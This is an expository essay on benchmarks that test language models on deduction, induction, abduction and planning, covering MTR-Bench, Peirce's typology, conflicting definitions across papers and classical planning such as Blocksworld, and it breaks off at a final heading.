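# Testing language models on inductive, abductive, deductive and planning reasoning

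## What the four reasoning types are and why tests are sorted by them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Training on a very large body of human writing sets its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million parameters and its third had 175 billion. Models of this size answer exam questions, write programs and play games, but the training task gives little indication of which of these a particular model does well. Researchers find out with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks given to every model under the same conditions, with a rule for scoring the answers.

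Many benchmarks cover one subject, such as school mathematics or programming. Others group their tasks by the kind of reasoning involved, and one such grouping has four types:

- Deduction is drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. All mammals have kidneys and all whales are mammals, so all whales have kidneys.
- Induction is inferring a general rule from particular observations. Every swan a traveller has seen was white, so she concludes that all swans are white (wrongly, since Australia has black ones).
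- Abduction is inferring a hypothesis that would explain an observation. A car will not start and there is a puddle under the engine, so the radiator has probably leaked.
- Planning is choosing a sequence of actions expected to reach a goal. Someone with three errands works out an order that gets him to the bank before it closes.

The whale and car examples come from *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022), and the swan example comes from *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). Both papers are surveys of the field. *MTR-Bench* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that pairs each reasoning type with a class of interactive games, gives the fullest account of the four-way grouping.

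Most benchmarks are single-turn, meaning the model receives everything it needs in one message and replies once. An interactive task runs over several turns. A program called the environment holds facts that the model cannot see, called the hidden state. The model asks a question or makes a move, the environment returns feedback, and the exchange continues until the model succeeds or runs out of turns. For example, *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games* (2023) uses twenty questions to test deduction, recall of facts, keeping track of what is already known, and planning.

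In an interactive task, the model has to gather the evidence that the tester would supply in a one-shot question, and a badly chosen query wastes a turn. Li and colleagues make sure that none of their games has a shortcut that lets the model avoid gathering evidence. In their word-guessing game, they put the chance of guessing a four-letter word on the first try at (1/26)⁴, about one in 457,000. That calculation treats every string of letters as equally likely. The real odds are better because the hidden word is an English word, but a lucky guess is still too unlikely to matter.

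### Where the scheme comes from

Three of the four types go back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Until about 1865, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, logicians commonly divided arguments into two classes, the necessary (deductive) and the probable (inductive). Peirce split the second class in two. He did it by rearranging the parts of a single argument, which the encyclopedia illustrates with an urn of coloured balls. The argument has three parts:

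- Rule: all the balls in this urn are red.
- Case: all the balls in this sample come from this urn.
- Result: all the balls in this sample are red.

Deduction goes from rule and case to result, and its conclusion must be true if the premises are. Induction goes from case and result to rule. Its conclusion can be false, because the urn may contain a blue ball that the sample missed. Abduction, which Peirce also called hypothesis, goes from rule and result to case. It can also be wrong, since the red balls may have come from somewhere else, and Peirce considered it closer to an educated guess than to an argument from a sample.

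Peirce kept revising the scheme. In his later work the three inferences became phases of scientific method. An investigator forms a hypothesis to explain something surprising (abduction), works out what else would have to be true (deduction), and runs experiments to see whether it is (induction). If the experiments contradict the hypothesis, the investigator forms another. By then Peirce used "induction" for the whole process of testing a hypothesis, which is much broader than generalising from a sample. He sometimes counted reasoning by analogy as induction and sometimes as abduction.

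Surveys of language-model research adopted the three inferences, mostly without this history. Huang and Chang's survey, published in a conference volume in 2023, defines deduction, induction and abduction as main categories and mentions analogical, causal and probabilistic reasoning more briefly. Li and colleagues cite this survey for their own types. But Huang and Chang treat planning, like problem solving and decision making, as something a model can do better once it can reason, not as a type of reasoning. Peng and colleagues similarly put the three logical types under "core ability" and planning under "agent", the later stage at which a model acts on real problems. Li and colleagues instead list planning as a fourth type of reasoning, rather than as something reasoning is used for.

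Other papers on language models list different types of reasoning, so "the four types" does not always mean the same four. *Towards LogiGLUE* (2023), which combines a survey with a benchmark, covers only Peirce's three. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* has four types, but its fourth is analogy. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports separate scores for deduction, abduction and analogy. Not everyone accepts the split between induction and abduction, either. *Logical Reasoning over Natural Language as Knowledge Representation* (2023) describes it as controversial even among those who want more than two classes, and *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026) points out that some definitions of induction are broad enough to include all of abduction.

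### The design of MTR-Bench

Li and colleagues, at the University of Science and Technology of China and the Alibaba Group, released the first version of MTR-Bench in May 2025. The revised paper, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), appeared in July 2026 as a long paper in the proceedings of the 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, held in San Diego. The models it compares, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, date from early 2025 or before, so its scores reflect that period and are more dated than the benchmark's design.

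The benchmark has 40 games, 32 adapted from problems on Codeforces, a programming contest website, and eight from logic puzzles on the *New York Times* website. Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort a larger pool of such problems into four predefined classes. People then checked the sorting, and the team picked ten problems from each class. They rewrote each problem by hand as a game, with rules of interaction, a required format for moves and a short sample exchange.

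| Game class | What the model faces | Type the authors link to it |
|---|---|---|
| Information Probing | Hidden facts that stay fixed | Induction |
| Dynamic Adaptation | A hidden answer that changes by set rules as the game goes on | Abduction |
| State Operation | Hidden mechanics that the model discovers by acting | Deduction |
| Strategic Gaming | An opponent that makes moves of its own | Planning |

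The paper supports the link between each class of games and a reasoning type with an argument and one example game per class. It concedes that most of the games require a combination of reasoning skills. Each class is labeled with the skill that the paper considers most prominent in it.

Three programs run each game. The generator creates an instance at a chosen difficulty, the monitor checks each move and returns feedback, and the evaluator computes the scores from the finished exchange. In a game about finding impostors among six players, for example, the generator picks the impostors at random, the monitor reports whether they form the majority in any group of three the model names, and the evaluator records whether the final list was right. The model has at most 15 turns. No person takes part, which is the main practical difference from GameArena, an earlier benchmark that had only three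 games and required people to play against the model.

Each of the benchmark's 40 games has an easy, a medium and a hard version, with 30 instances of each, for a total of 3,600. The harder versions are mostly just larger. The impostor game, for example, has six players in the easy version, nine in the medium and twelve in the hard. The team chose the sizes by running o3-mini on ten instances at a time and adjusting until its success fell off at a reasonable rate, so "hard" means hard for o3-mini, at least initially. If models improve, the generators can produce larger instances. They can also produce new instances whose answers a model cannot have seen in its training data, whereas the answers to a fixed set of questions may have been included.

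Li and colleagues use Codeforces difficulty ratings as a human comparison for MTR-Bench. The problems its games are based on are rated from 1700 to 3500, with an average of 2453, which they consider challenging even for highly skilled programmers. They call this a strong proxy for expert human performance, which seems too generous. The ratings are for the original problems, where a contestant has to write a program that works on every case, including very large ones. In MTR-Bench, the model plays a single small case by hand. A patient person who can't program could find the impostors among six players with pencil and paper.

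### The reasons for sorting tests by type

Separate scores for each reasoning type could show developers where a model is weak, which an overall score can't, so Li and colleagues offer their benchmark as a "diagnostic tool" for strengths and weaknesses. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* found that its leading models scored within three points of one another overall, but all of them did worse on deduction than on analogy. The paper treats such gaps as a guide to where training needs work.

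That inference holds only if the tasks in each group are about equally hard apart from the type of reasoning, and if the labels are right. If the deduction questions were simply longer or more convoluted, the same gap would appear but would not be evidence about deduction. Even simple puzzles can be mislabelled. Peng and colleagues illustrate inductive reasoning with a puzzle from bAbI, a set of simple test questions: sheep are afraid of wolves, Gertrude is a sheep, what is Gertrude afraid of? Their example of deductive reasoning is that Lily is a swan and is white, Greg is a swan, so what colour is Greg? By the definitions above, these labels are the wrong way round, because the answer about Gertrude follows necessarily from the puzzle, while the answer about Greg is a generalisation from one swan. *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?* (2023) uses puzzles of the same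 two forms, with scrambled names in place of the animals, and gives them the opposite labels. A model that was good at one form and bad at the other would be rated strong in deduction under one scheme and strong in induction under the other.

A second motive is to cover more kinds of reasoning. Li and colleagues complain that most reasoning tests pose single-turn problems in a few areas such as mathematics, logic and code, and one of their results suggests that skill in those areas does not transfer well to others. They tested several "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained on the output of R1. These models are strong at mathematics and programming but did little or no better in the games than ordinary models of the same series, which tests of mathematics and code alone would not have shown.

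Sorting tests by reasoning type helps with coverage only if the list of types is nearly complete, and the surveys that add analogy or causal reasoning give reason to doubt that it is. It is also unclear how much of MTR-Bench's novelty comes from the types. Its games differ from a mathematics test mainly because the model has to gather information over many turns, which would be true however they were sorted. The benchmark also only partly moves away from code, since four fifths of the games started out as programming problems. Models can play them without writing programs, but hidden arrays, permutations and bitwise operations appear throughout the Information Probing class.

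The types can also guide training. Li and colleagues suggest that their environments could be used to train particular reasoning skills, and Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach with Peirce's three types in *Beyond 'Aha!'*. They built one sort of puzzle for each type, giving the model two of three elements (hypothesis, rule and observation) and asking for the third. For deduction, the model looked for a way to make a set of logical formulas true. For induction, it filled in the missing term of a sequence, and for abduction, it worked back from a conclusion to the fewest assumptions that would support it. They trained a separate copy of the same model on each sort of puzzle, rewarding correct answers, and then merged the three copies using a weighted sum of their parameters.

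The merged models did better than the originals on seven tests of mathematics, code and science that contained no such puzzles. The average rose from 35.3 to 37.8 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 44.6 to 48.1 per cent for one with 32 billion. Practice on the puzzles therefore carried over to other tasks, which supports training this way. It is less clear whether dividing the training by type of inference contributed much. In the smaller model, each specialist improved by a similar amount, between 1.2 and 1.7 points, whichever type it had practised. In the larger one, the deduction specialist reached 48.1 per cent by itself, and merging in the other two did not raise the average.

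Hu and colleagues also found that the three specialists made different mistakes. If a mathematics question counted as correct whenever at least one specialist got it right, the combined score would be about 11 points higher than the original model's. The researchers take this as a sign that the skills complement one another. Three copies trained on the same sort of puzzle would probably also differ in their mistakes, though perhaps by less.

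Using the types to guide training assumes that a model can learn each one as a separate skill and then apply it to unfamiliar tasks. The puzzles cast some doubt on this. Hu and colleagues describe solving their deduction puzzle as making a provisional guess, deriving its consequences, spotting contradictions and revising the guess, which sounds a lot like Peirce's whole cycle. *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier training work, including that of Hu and colleagues, for often combining the three inferences and so overlooking what each contributes. The study trains models from two families on symbolic tasks for deduction, induction and abduction, then tests them on the symbolic tasks they did not practise and on realistic questions that require world knowledge.

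## Defining deduction, induction and abduction so that tasks can be told apart

Sorting tasks by reasoning type requires definitions that lead different people to classify the same task the same way. Peirce's early definitions come close, because they depend only on which statements a reasoner starts from and which one she concludes. His best-known example, from 1878, uses a bag of beans but has the same three parts as the urn example (rule, case and result).

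| Inference | Starts from | Concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans from this bag are white. These beans are from this bag. | These beans are white. |
| Induction | These beans are from this bag. These beans are white. | All the beans from this bag are white. |
| Abduction | All the beans from this bag are white. These beans are white. | These beans are from this bag. |

*Non-Axiomatic Term Logic* (2022) has the same pattern in symbols. Let S be the beans on the table, M the beans from the bag and P white things, and read S → M as "S is M":

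- Deduction: from S → M and M → P, conclude S → P.
- Induction: from S → M and S → P, conclude M → P.
- Abduction: from M → P and S → P, conclude S → M.

The symbols leave out part of Peirce's story. He imagined walking into a room with several bags of different beans, seeing a handful of white ones on the table, and finding after a search that one bag held only white beans. Guessing that the handful came from that bag is reasonable because the other bags hold other kinds. Without that background the inference is weak, and as a deduction it commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent (if A then B; B; therefore A). The symbols also leave out how someone drew the handful, which matters for the induction because beans scooped off the top are poor evidence about the bottom of the bag.

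### Two known, one unknown

Researchers who work on language models often rename the parts. The case becomes the hypothesis (H) and the result becomes the observation (O), while the rule (R) keeps its name. Hu and colleagues, whose training puzzles follow this scheme, write the three inferences as follows:

- Deduction: H + R → O
- Induction: H + O → R
- Abduction: O + R → H

For a machine that turns one number into another, the rule is what the machine does, the hypothesis is the number that went in, and the observation is the number that came out.

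For deduction, suppose the machine squares numbers and −3 went in. Then 9 comes out.

For induction, suppose the machine turns 2 into 4 and 3 into 9. Perhaps it squares numbers, but multiplying by five and subtracting six would give the same results. Putting in 4 would decide between these two rules, since the first gives 16 and the second gives 14, but more complicated rules would still fit all three results.

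For abduction, suppose the machine squares numbers and 9 came out. Either 3 or −3 went in. If people mostly put in positive numbers, 3 is the better guess.

If the machine accepts only positive numbers, only 3 could have produced the 9, so the conclusion is certain. The inference is still an abduction under the scheme, because it goes from a rule and an observation to a hypothesis. It is also a deduction, because the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Which part is missing therefore does not determine whether the conclusion is certain. Many puzzles fit both definitions, because puzzles with exactly one answer are the easiest to mark.

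It is also easy to lose track of which part is missing. Hu and colleagues' deduction puzzle asks the model to make a set of logical formulas true by assigning "true" or "false" to each variable. The formulas are the rule (R), the assignment is the hypothesis (H), and the fact that all the formulas are true is the observation (O). Checking a proposed assignment would be deduction, H + R → O. But the model has to find the assignment, which is O + R → H, their own formula for abduction. Their induction puzzle fits the scheme better, though not perfectly, because the model has to work out the rule behind a sequence but answers with the missing term instead of the rule.

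The names of the parts vary as well. *Distance Geometry and Data Science* (2019) also rearranges three elements, but it calls the general rule a "hypothesis" and the particular case a "prediction". Abduction then goes from hypothesis and observation to prediction. Anyone who compared only the letters would mistake this for induction as Hu and colleagues define it.

### What sets deduction apart

New information can overturn the conclusion of an inductive or abductive inference, but not of a deductive one. Logicians call deduction monotonic, meaning that if A is enough to prove B, then A and C together are too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an example of an inference that isn't monotonic. Tim and Harry had a row that ended their friendship, and now someone has seen them jogging together. The best explanation seems to be that they have made up. Then we learn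 that they are former business partners who still have financial matters to discuss. The conclusion no longer looks safe, although both original premises are still true.

Deduction also differs in that its conclusion adds nothing to its premises. An inference whose conclusion goes beyond its premises is called ampliative. The rule and the case already contain the deductive conclusion that these beans are white, but the inductive conclusion that all the beans in the bag are white covers beans that nobody has looked at.

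| Property | Deduction | Induction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New premises can overturn the conclusion | No | Yes | Yes |
| The conclusion goes beyond the premises | No | Yes | Yes |

*Wiring the 'Why'* has a similar table with "defeasible" as a third property, but treats this as practically the same as "non-monotonic". Induction and abduction have identical entries in every row of its table.

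Peirce distinguished all three in a formula quoted in *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020). Deduction proves that something "must be", induction shows that something "actually is operative", and abduction only suggests that something "may be". But the formula separates induction from abduction by confidence, which depends at least as much on the evidence as on the type of inference. For example, seeing two white swans supports a rule about all swans (induction) much more weakly than a puddle of coolant and an empty radiator support the explanation that there is a leak (abduction).

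The likeness goes deeper than the table. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Adaptivity*, give formal definitions of all three types. In a deduction, each step must follow necessarily from the input and the steps before it, and so must the answer. In an induction, the reasoner has examples, each consisting of an input xᵢ and an output yᵢ, and picks the simplest rule h that fits them all:

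h* = the h with the smallest C(h), subject to h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i

Here C(h) measures how complex a rule is. In an abduction, the reasoner has observations O and background knowledge B, and picks the most probable hypothesis that would account for the observations:

H* = the H with the largest p(H | O, B), subject to B and H together entailing O

These look like different procedures, but a little algebra shows otherwise. Wu and colleagues note that complexity can be measured as C(h) = −log p(h), where p(h) is the probability of the rule before any examples come in. The simplest rule is then the one with the highest prior probability among those that fit. For abduction, Bayes' theorem gives:

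p(H | O, B) = p(O | H, B) × p(H | B) / p(O | B)

Since H and B entail O, the first term on the right equals 1. The denominator is the same for every hypothesis, so the best hypothesis is the one with the largest p(H | B). In both induction and abduction, then, the reasoner discards the candidates that conflict with the evidence and keeps the one with the highest prior probability. The only remaining difference is that inductive candidates are rules from inputs to outputs, while abductive candidates can be statements of any sort.

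### The boundary between induction and abduction

In 1878 Peirce distinguished induction from abduction, which he then called hypothesis, by what the conclusion is about. In induction, we extend what we have observed to similar cases we have not observed. In abduction, we conclude that something exists that differs in kind from anything we have observed. A formula for how water expands with heat, fitted to a series of measurements, is an induction. The theory that a gas consists of tiny particles striking the walls of its container is an abduction, and it explains why doubling the pressure on a gas roughly halves its volume. Both conclusions are general, so by this criterion abduction can produce a new law, which the scheme of two knowns and one unknown rules out.

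In his encyclopedia entry on abduction, the philosopher Igor Douven distinguishes abduction from induction by the grounds for the conclusion. Abduction is based on what would best explain the evidence, and induction only on observed frequencies or statistics. One of his examples of induction is that 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, Louise is a Flemish college student, and so Louise speaks both. Peirce would have called this a deduction with an only probable conclusion, because it applies a known proportion to a new case, Louise. It also fits H + R → O in the modern scheme.

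Under Douven's criterion, oddly, even the most familiar sort of induction can count as abduction, depending on why someone draws the conclusion. Say a person has seen many grey elephants and none of any other colour, and infers that all elephants are grey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as abduction if she infers it because it would best explain what she has seen, but if she merely projects the frequency, it is induction. The criterion is therefore hard to use on language models, because a tester can see the question and the answer but can't be confident about the grounds. Models can write out their reasoning, but what they write is not always what led to the answer.

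In a 1965 paper, translated into Spanish as *Inferencia a la mejor explicación*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman went further and argued that induction from instances is not a justified form of inference in its own right. Where it seems justified, it is in his view a special case of "inference to the best explanation", in which someone accepts a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than any rival would. Suppose the traveller who saw only white swans learns that they all belonged to one breeder, who sells off birds of any other colour. She has still seen just as many white swans, but the breeder's selection now explains why they were all white, so she no longer has a reason to generalise.

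Aizawa argues in *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* that this claim about induction was the main thesis of Harman's paper, which was not primarily a theory of how scientists interpret experimental results. Benchmark papers that cite Harman's paper as an account of scientific reasoning therefore use it for something other than its main purpose.

Other writers instead treat abduction as a kind of induction. *Wiring the 'Why'* mentions two sources of this view. John Stuart Mill's influence led many people to call every method of finding causes "induction", and in 1988 the philosopher Paul Thagard defined induction as any inference that expands knowledge under uncertainty. The view has some merit, since a mechanic who sees the puddle infers a leak partly because puddles and leaks have gone together before. It works less well for causes that nobody has observed. When the physicist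 J. J. Thomson concluded that cathode rays were streams of negatively charged particles, he had no statistics about such particles to go on, but he could see no other explanation for how electric and magnetic forces deflected the rays. His inference is still inductive in Thagard's sense, but that sense covers everything except deduction, so it is of little use for sorting tasks.

I think Harman has the better of this argument as far as justification goes, but that does not settle how to label a test.

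Even if induction is a special case of abduction, scoring the two separately might still be informative, because one can be harder than the other.

Peirce later saw the three inferences as phases of an inquiry. This view moves the dividing line again, to the point where forming a hypothesis ends and testing it begins. Abduction is the opening phase, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives the form he proposed for it. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

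In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out a problem with this. Peirce said that abduction is the only kind of inference that introduces new ideas, but A already appears in the second premise, so the reasoner must have thought of it beforehand. Frankfurt considered reading abduction as a filter for hypotheses worth testing. He rejected that too, because infinitely many hypotheses could account for any given fact, and a filter that lets them all through is not much use. Douven replies that accounting for a fact may take less than making it a matter of course. If making it a matter of course means explaining it satisfactorily, only a handful of hypotheses may pass.

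### Generating a hypothesis and selecting one

Frankfurt's objection shows that "abduction" can mean both thinking of possible explanations and choosing among them. Peirce wrote mostly about the first and Harman about the second. The philosopher Peter Lipton later combined them into a two-stage process, and *Wiring the 'Why'* uses that process as its working definition of abduction for language models.

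A test of abduction can cover thinking of explanations, choosing among them, or both. In textbook inference to the best explanation, the reasoner compares a list of candidate explanations for some evidence and infers that the best one is true. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that this may be only "the best of a bad lot", since the true explanation may not be on the list. A multiple-choice test avoids this problem because the designer includes the right answer, but it doesn't test whether the model could have thought of that answer itself. An open question does, but it is harder to mark because more than one answer can be acceptable. For example, a wet floor could mean a leaking pipe or a spilled drink.

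Even a multiple-choice test can leave the type of inference unclear. For *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 abduction problems and converted them into 216 deduction problems by swapping the observation and the hypothesis. The answer options in each problem are a statement, its negation and "neither". In one abduction problem, the rule is that all people who had a fun time are smiling, and the observation is that these people are smiling. The correct answer is that they had a fun time, which would explain the smiles. In the deduction task, the correct answer for premises of this form is "neither", because people may smile for other reasons. The correct answer for the same premises therefore depends on the task, which the model can identify only from the instructions.

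Without worked examples, GPT-4 got 72 per cent of the deduction problems right and 42 per cent of the abduction problems. Abe and colleagues conclude that the models they tested are generally worse at abduction, and suggest that training data may contain fewer examples of it. GPT-4 may also have picked whichever option was certain to be true, whether or not it explained the observation. Half of the abduction problems have "neither" as the correct answer, and GPT-4 got none of these right, against 80 to 93 per cent of the rest. In every "neither" problem, one of the other two options follows deductively from the premises but counts as wrong because it does not explain the observation.

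The results with worked examples fit this reading for Llama 3 70B but not for GPT-4. After eight examples, Llama 3 70B rose from 1 to 63 per cent on the "neither" problems and from 37 to 75 per cent on abduction overall, as if it had learned what the task required. GPT-4 fell to 29 per cent overall. These models are old, and the experiment limited their replies to ten tokens (word fragments), which left no room to work the problem out. A newer model would face the same difficulty with the instructions.

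### How benchmark authors define the types

MTR-Bench (Li and colleagues) defines the types of reasoning by the kind of conclusion the model reaches. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026), which presents a large set of interactive games, defines them by what the model receives and what stays hidden. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), a survey of how language models discover hypotheses, follows Peirce's later view.

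| Type | Li and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | He and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Deriving specific conclusions from known rules or logical implications | Deriving a conclusion that complete rules and starting conditions fully determine | Applying a hypothesis to derive its consequences |
| Induction | Forming general conclusions from patterns in specific observations | Inferring a hidden rule from examples | Testing a hypothesis against new evidence |
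| Abduction | Inferring the most plausible explanation from limited evidence | Inferring the most plausible cause or configuration behind an outcome | Forming hypotheses that would explain the observations |

The definitions of deduction are similar, but those of induction and abduction conflict over one of the most common tasks in the field, finding a rule from examples. Working out that the number machine squares its input is induction for Li and Fan and their colleagues. For He and Chen it is abduction, and induction starts only when someone puts in 4 to see whether 16 comes out. In their example, a person who has seen 99 white swans believes that all swans are white, and then meets a black one. She uses induction if she lowers her confidence to "almost all swans are white", and abduction if she comes up with the idea that a swan's colour depends on its habitat.

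He and Chen chose Peirce's framework partly because it prevents confusion between abduction and induction. It does so within their survey but adds to the confusion across the field, because a high score for "induction" could mean that a model is good at finding rules or good at checking them. *Wiring the 'Why'* also counts some rule-finding as abduction, including puzzles in which the model sees pairs of coloured grids and works out how one turns into the other. The survey reports that Luo and colleagues found abduction the easiest of the three types for language models in 2023, while Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues found in 2025 that models often struggle with it despite being good at deduction. The models and tasks differed, so the definitions may not fully explain the difference in results, but the results can't be compared without checking that "abduction" meant the same thing in both studies.

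Each set of definitions also has its own difficulty. Li and colleagues define induction as reaching general conclusions, but their example, working out which players in a group are impostors, reaches a conclusion only about those particular players.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that several rules may fit the examples in an inductive game, and require the model to find the one the designer intended. If the designer intended squaring, a model that saw only 2 become 4 and 3 become 9 and answered "multiply by five and subtract six" would be marked wrong, even though its rule fits both examples. Choosing the simplest rule, as in the definition by Wu and colleagues, is less arbitrary, provided that the designer and the model apply the same standard of simplicity. In an interactive game the model can also request more examples, which helps if it requests one for which the rival rules give different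 results.

He and Chen require a hypothesis to entail the observations. A program can check this when the hypothesis is in a formal language, but entailment alone does not make a hypothesis an explanation. For example, "the floor is wet" entails that the floor is wet but does not explain why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly any philosopher of science now thinks that entailment is sufficient. In practice, researchers add further checks. One hypothesis-generating system that He and Chen describe also checks that the hypothesis is not just a copy of the text the model was shown.

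### Questions to ask of a task

A designer can avoid most of these disputes by describing the task before naming its type. Four questions cover the main points:

1. What does the model start with? The list should include any everyday knowledge the task relies on.
2. What does it have to find? A consequence of a known rule and case suggests deduction, a rule suggests induction, and hidden facts behind an observation suggest abduction. (A series of actions suggests planning.) The thing to be found may differ from the answer the model submits, as with the missing term of a sequence.
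3. Do the premises allow only one answer? If they do, a model can solve the task by deduction, whatever the answer to the second question.
4. Is the answer general or particular? A particular answer is a reason to doubt the label "induction", at least when that means inferring a rule.

| Task | Starts with | Has to find | Only one answer? | General or particular? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 goes into a squaring machine | Rule and input | Output | Yes | Particular |
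| A machine turns 2 into 4 and 3 into 9 | Inputs and outputs | Rule | No | General |
| 9 comes out of a squaring machine | Rule and output | Input | Only if inputs must be positive | Particular |
| Hu and colleagues' logical formulas | Formulas that must all be true | Values of the variables | Depends on the formulas | Particular |
| Abe and colleagues' smiling people | Rule and observation | An explanation of the smiles | No | Particular |

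In an interactive task, the range of possible answers can narrow as the model plays. Fan and colleagues describe a game in which the environment picks a number from 1 to 4, and the model may ask whether it is odd, greater than 2, or equal to a particular number. At the start any answer would be a guess, but once the model learns that the number is odd and greater than 2, the number must be 3. If the environment's replies count as premises, this last step is a deduction, as it is in any game where the model keeps asking until one possibility is left. A designer who calls such a game inductive or abductive has to say which earlier step the label refers to, and whether a model could win without taking that step.

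## Planning as the fourth type and why its place is disputed

Deduction, induction and abduction each lead from some statements to another statement, while planning leads from a goal to a series of actions. Computer scientists studied planning for decades before language models existed, and they have an exact definition of its simplest form, the classical planning problem. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, built a benchmark for language models on this definition. A problem consists of:

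- facts that can be true or false, such as "block A is on the table" (a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment);
- actions, each with preconditions (facts that must be true before it), add effects (facts it makes true) and delete effects (facts it makes false);
- a start state;
- a goal, which is a set of facts that must be true at the end.

In symbols, action a is possible in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to the new state

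s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Any fact that the action neither adds nor deletes stays the same. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is possible when it is reached and the goal is true after the last one. An optimal plan has the lowest possible cost, which means the fewest actions if all actions cost the same.

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks around on a table. The hand holds one block at a time, and it can lift a block or stack another on it only if that block is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C is on block A, and blocks A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

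| Step | Action | Why it is possible | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is clear and the hand is empty | The hand holds C, and A is clear |
| 2 | Put C on the table | The hand holds C | C is on the table, and the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is clear and the hand is empty | The hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | The hand holds B, and C is clear | B is on C, and the hand is empty |
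| 5 | Pick up A | A is clear and the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | The hand holds A, and B is clear | A is on B, and the goal is true |

No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. The difficulty is in the order of the moves. Someone who starts with "B on C" can do it in two actions, but then A is at the bottom of a pile of three. Someone who starts with "A on B" has to take A off again before B can move. Planning researchers call this puzzle the Sussman anomaly, after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman.

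### Unknown effects and opponents

In a classical planning problem, the planner knows the start state and the effects of every action, so it can work out the whole plan before acting. If it doesn't know the effects, it has to try actions to see what they do, and a bad choice may be impossible to undo. In one MTR-Bench game, for instance, the model has to discover what the controls do while steering an agent through a maze. Working out the controls is induction and choosing the route is planning, but Li and colleagues put the game in the class they link to deduction.

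A player facing an opponent needs a strategy that gives a move for each situation that could come up, rather than a fixed sequence of actions, because the best move depends on the opponent's replies. If the opponent always has three possible replies, a strategy for four moves has to cover up to 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 situations.

The planning class in MTR-Bench consists of two-player games such as Knight Battle, so its planning score measures something different from a Blocksworld score. Li and colleagues say they made the opponent move at random because models struggled even against random play. Looking ahead still helps against a random opponent, but the model doesn't need to prepare for the strongest reply.

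### Planning by means of the other three

One objection to listing planning beside the three inferences is that it produces actions, which work or don't, rather than a belief, which is true or false. Someone who finds the finished tower and has a photograph of the blocks' earlier arrangement might infer that somebody carried out the six actions in the table. If the tower was built another way, that inference is wrong, but the six actions are still a good plan.

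Another objection is that planning may not require a distinct type of reasoning, since programs have planned using deduction, abduction and something close to induction.

Green's *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1969) showed how to plan by deduction. His program, QA3, solved puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi by proving theorems. As Raphael (1970) summarises the method in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, logical axioms describe the situation, and the program proves that a state with the desired properties exists. The proof is constructive, meaning that it produces such a state instead of only showing that there must be one. For the blocks, it would produce "the state after stacking A on B, in the state after picking up A, in the state after stacking B on C", and so on back to the start. Reading that description from the inside out gives the plan.

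Raphael also points out the main drawback, which is that the program must prove again after every action that everything irrelevant is unchanged. After the hand lifts C, for example, the program must prove that B is still on the table. STRIPS, a planner from 1971, avoided this by listing the facts each action adds and deletes, as in the definition above, and assuming that nothing else changes.

In 1992 Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed turning planning into a satisfiability problem, in which a program looks for true-or-false values that make a set of formulas true. Each fact at each moment has a variable, as does each action at each step. The formulas describe the start and the goal, require each action's preconditions and effects, and forbid any other changes. Three blocks give 16 possible facts and 18 possible actions, so a six-step plan needs 16 × 7 + 18 × 6 = 220 variables. With five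 steps or fewer, no values make all the formulas true, which proves that there is no shorter plan. With six, the true action variables give the plan.

In *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability*, Kautz recalls that treating planning as satisfiability began as a way to generate interesting satisfiability problems and did not look practical for planning. Four years later it was competitive with the best planners. Other methods then overtook it, and many researchers had dismissed it as a fluke before it surprised them by winning a first place. The deduction puzzle used by Hu and colleagues is also a satisfiability problem.

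The computer scientist Murray Shanahan treated planning as abduction. His planner uses the event calculus, a logical language for describing when events happen and what effects they have. It treats the goal as an observation to be explained and searches for actions that would entail it, given the start state and the known effects. This fits the definition of abduction by Wu and colleagues, except that the aim in planning is to find actions that work, preferably efficiently, rather than the most probable ones.

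A planner uses induction when it generalises from solved problems. *GenePlan* (2026) uses a language model to evolve generalised plans, which are meant to solve a whole class of problems instead of one. It scored 0.91, where 1 means every plan is as efficient as the best reference plan. Fast Downward, a conventional planner that works on each problem separately, scored 0.93 with a limit of 30 minutes.

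### What a separate test of planning can find

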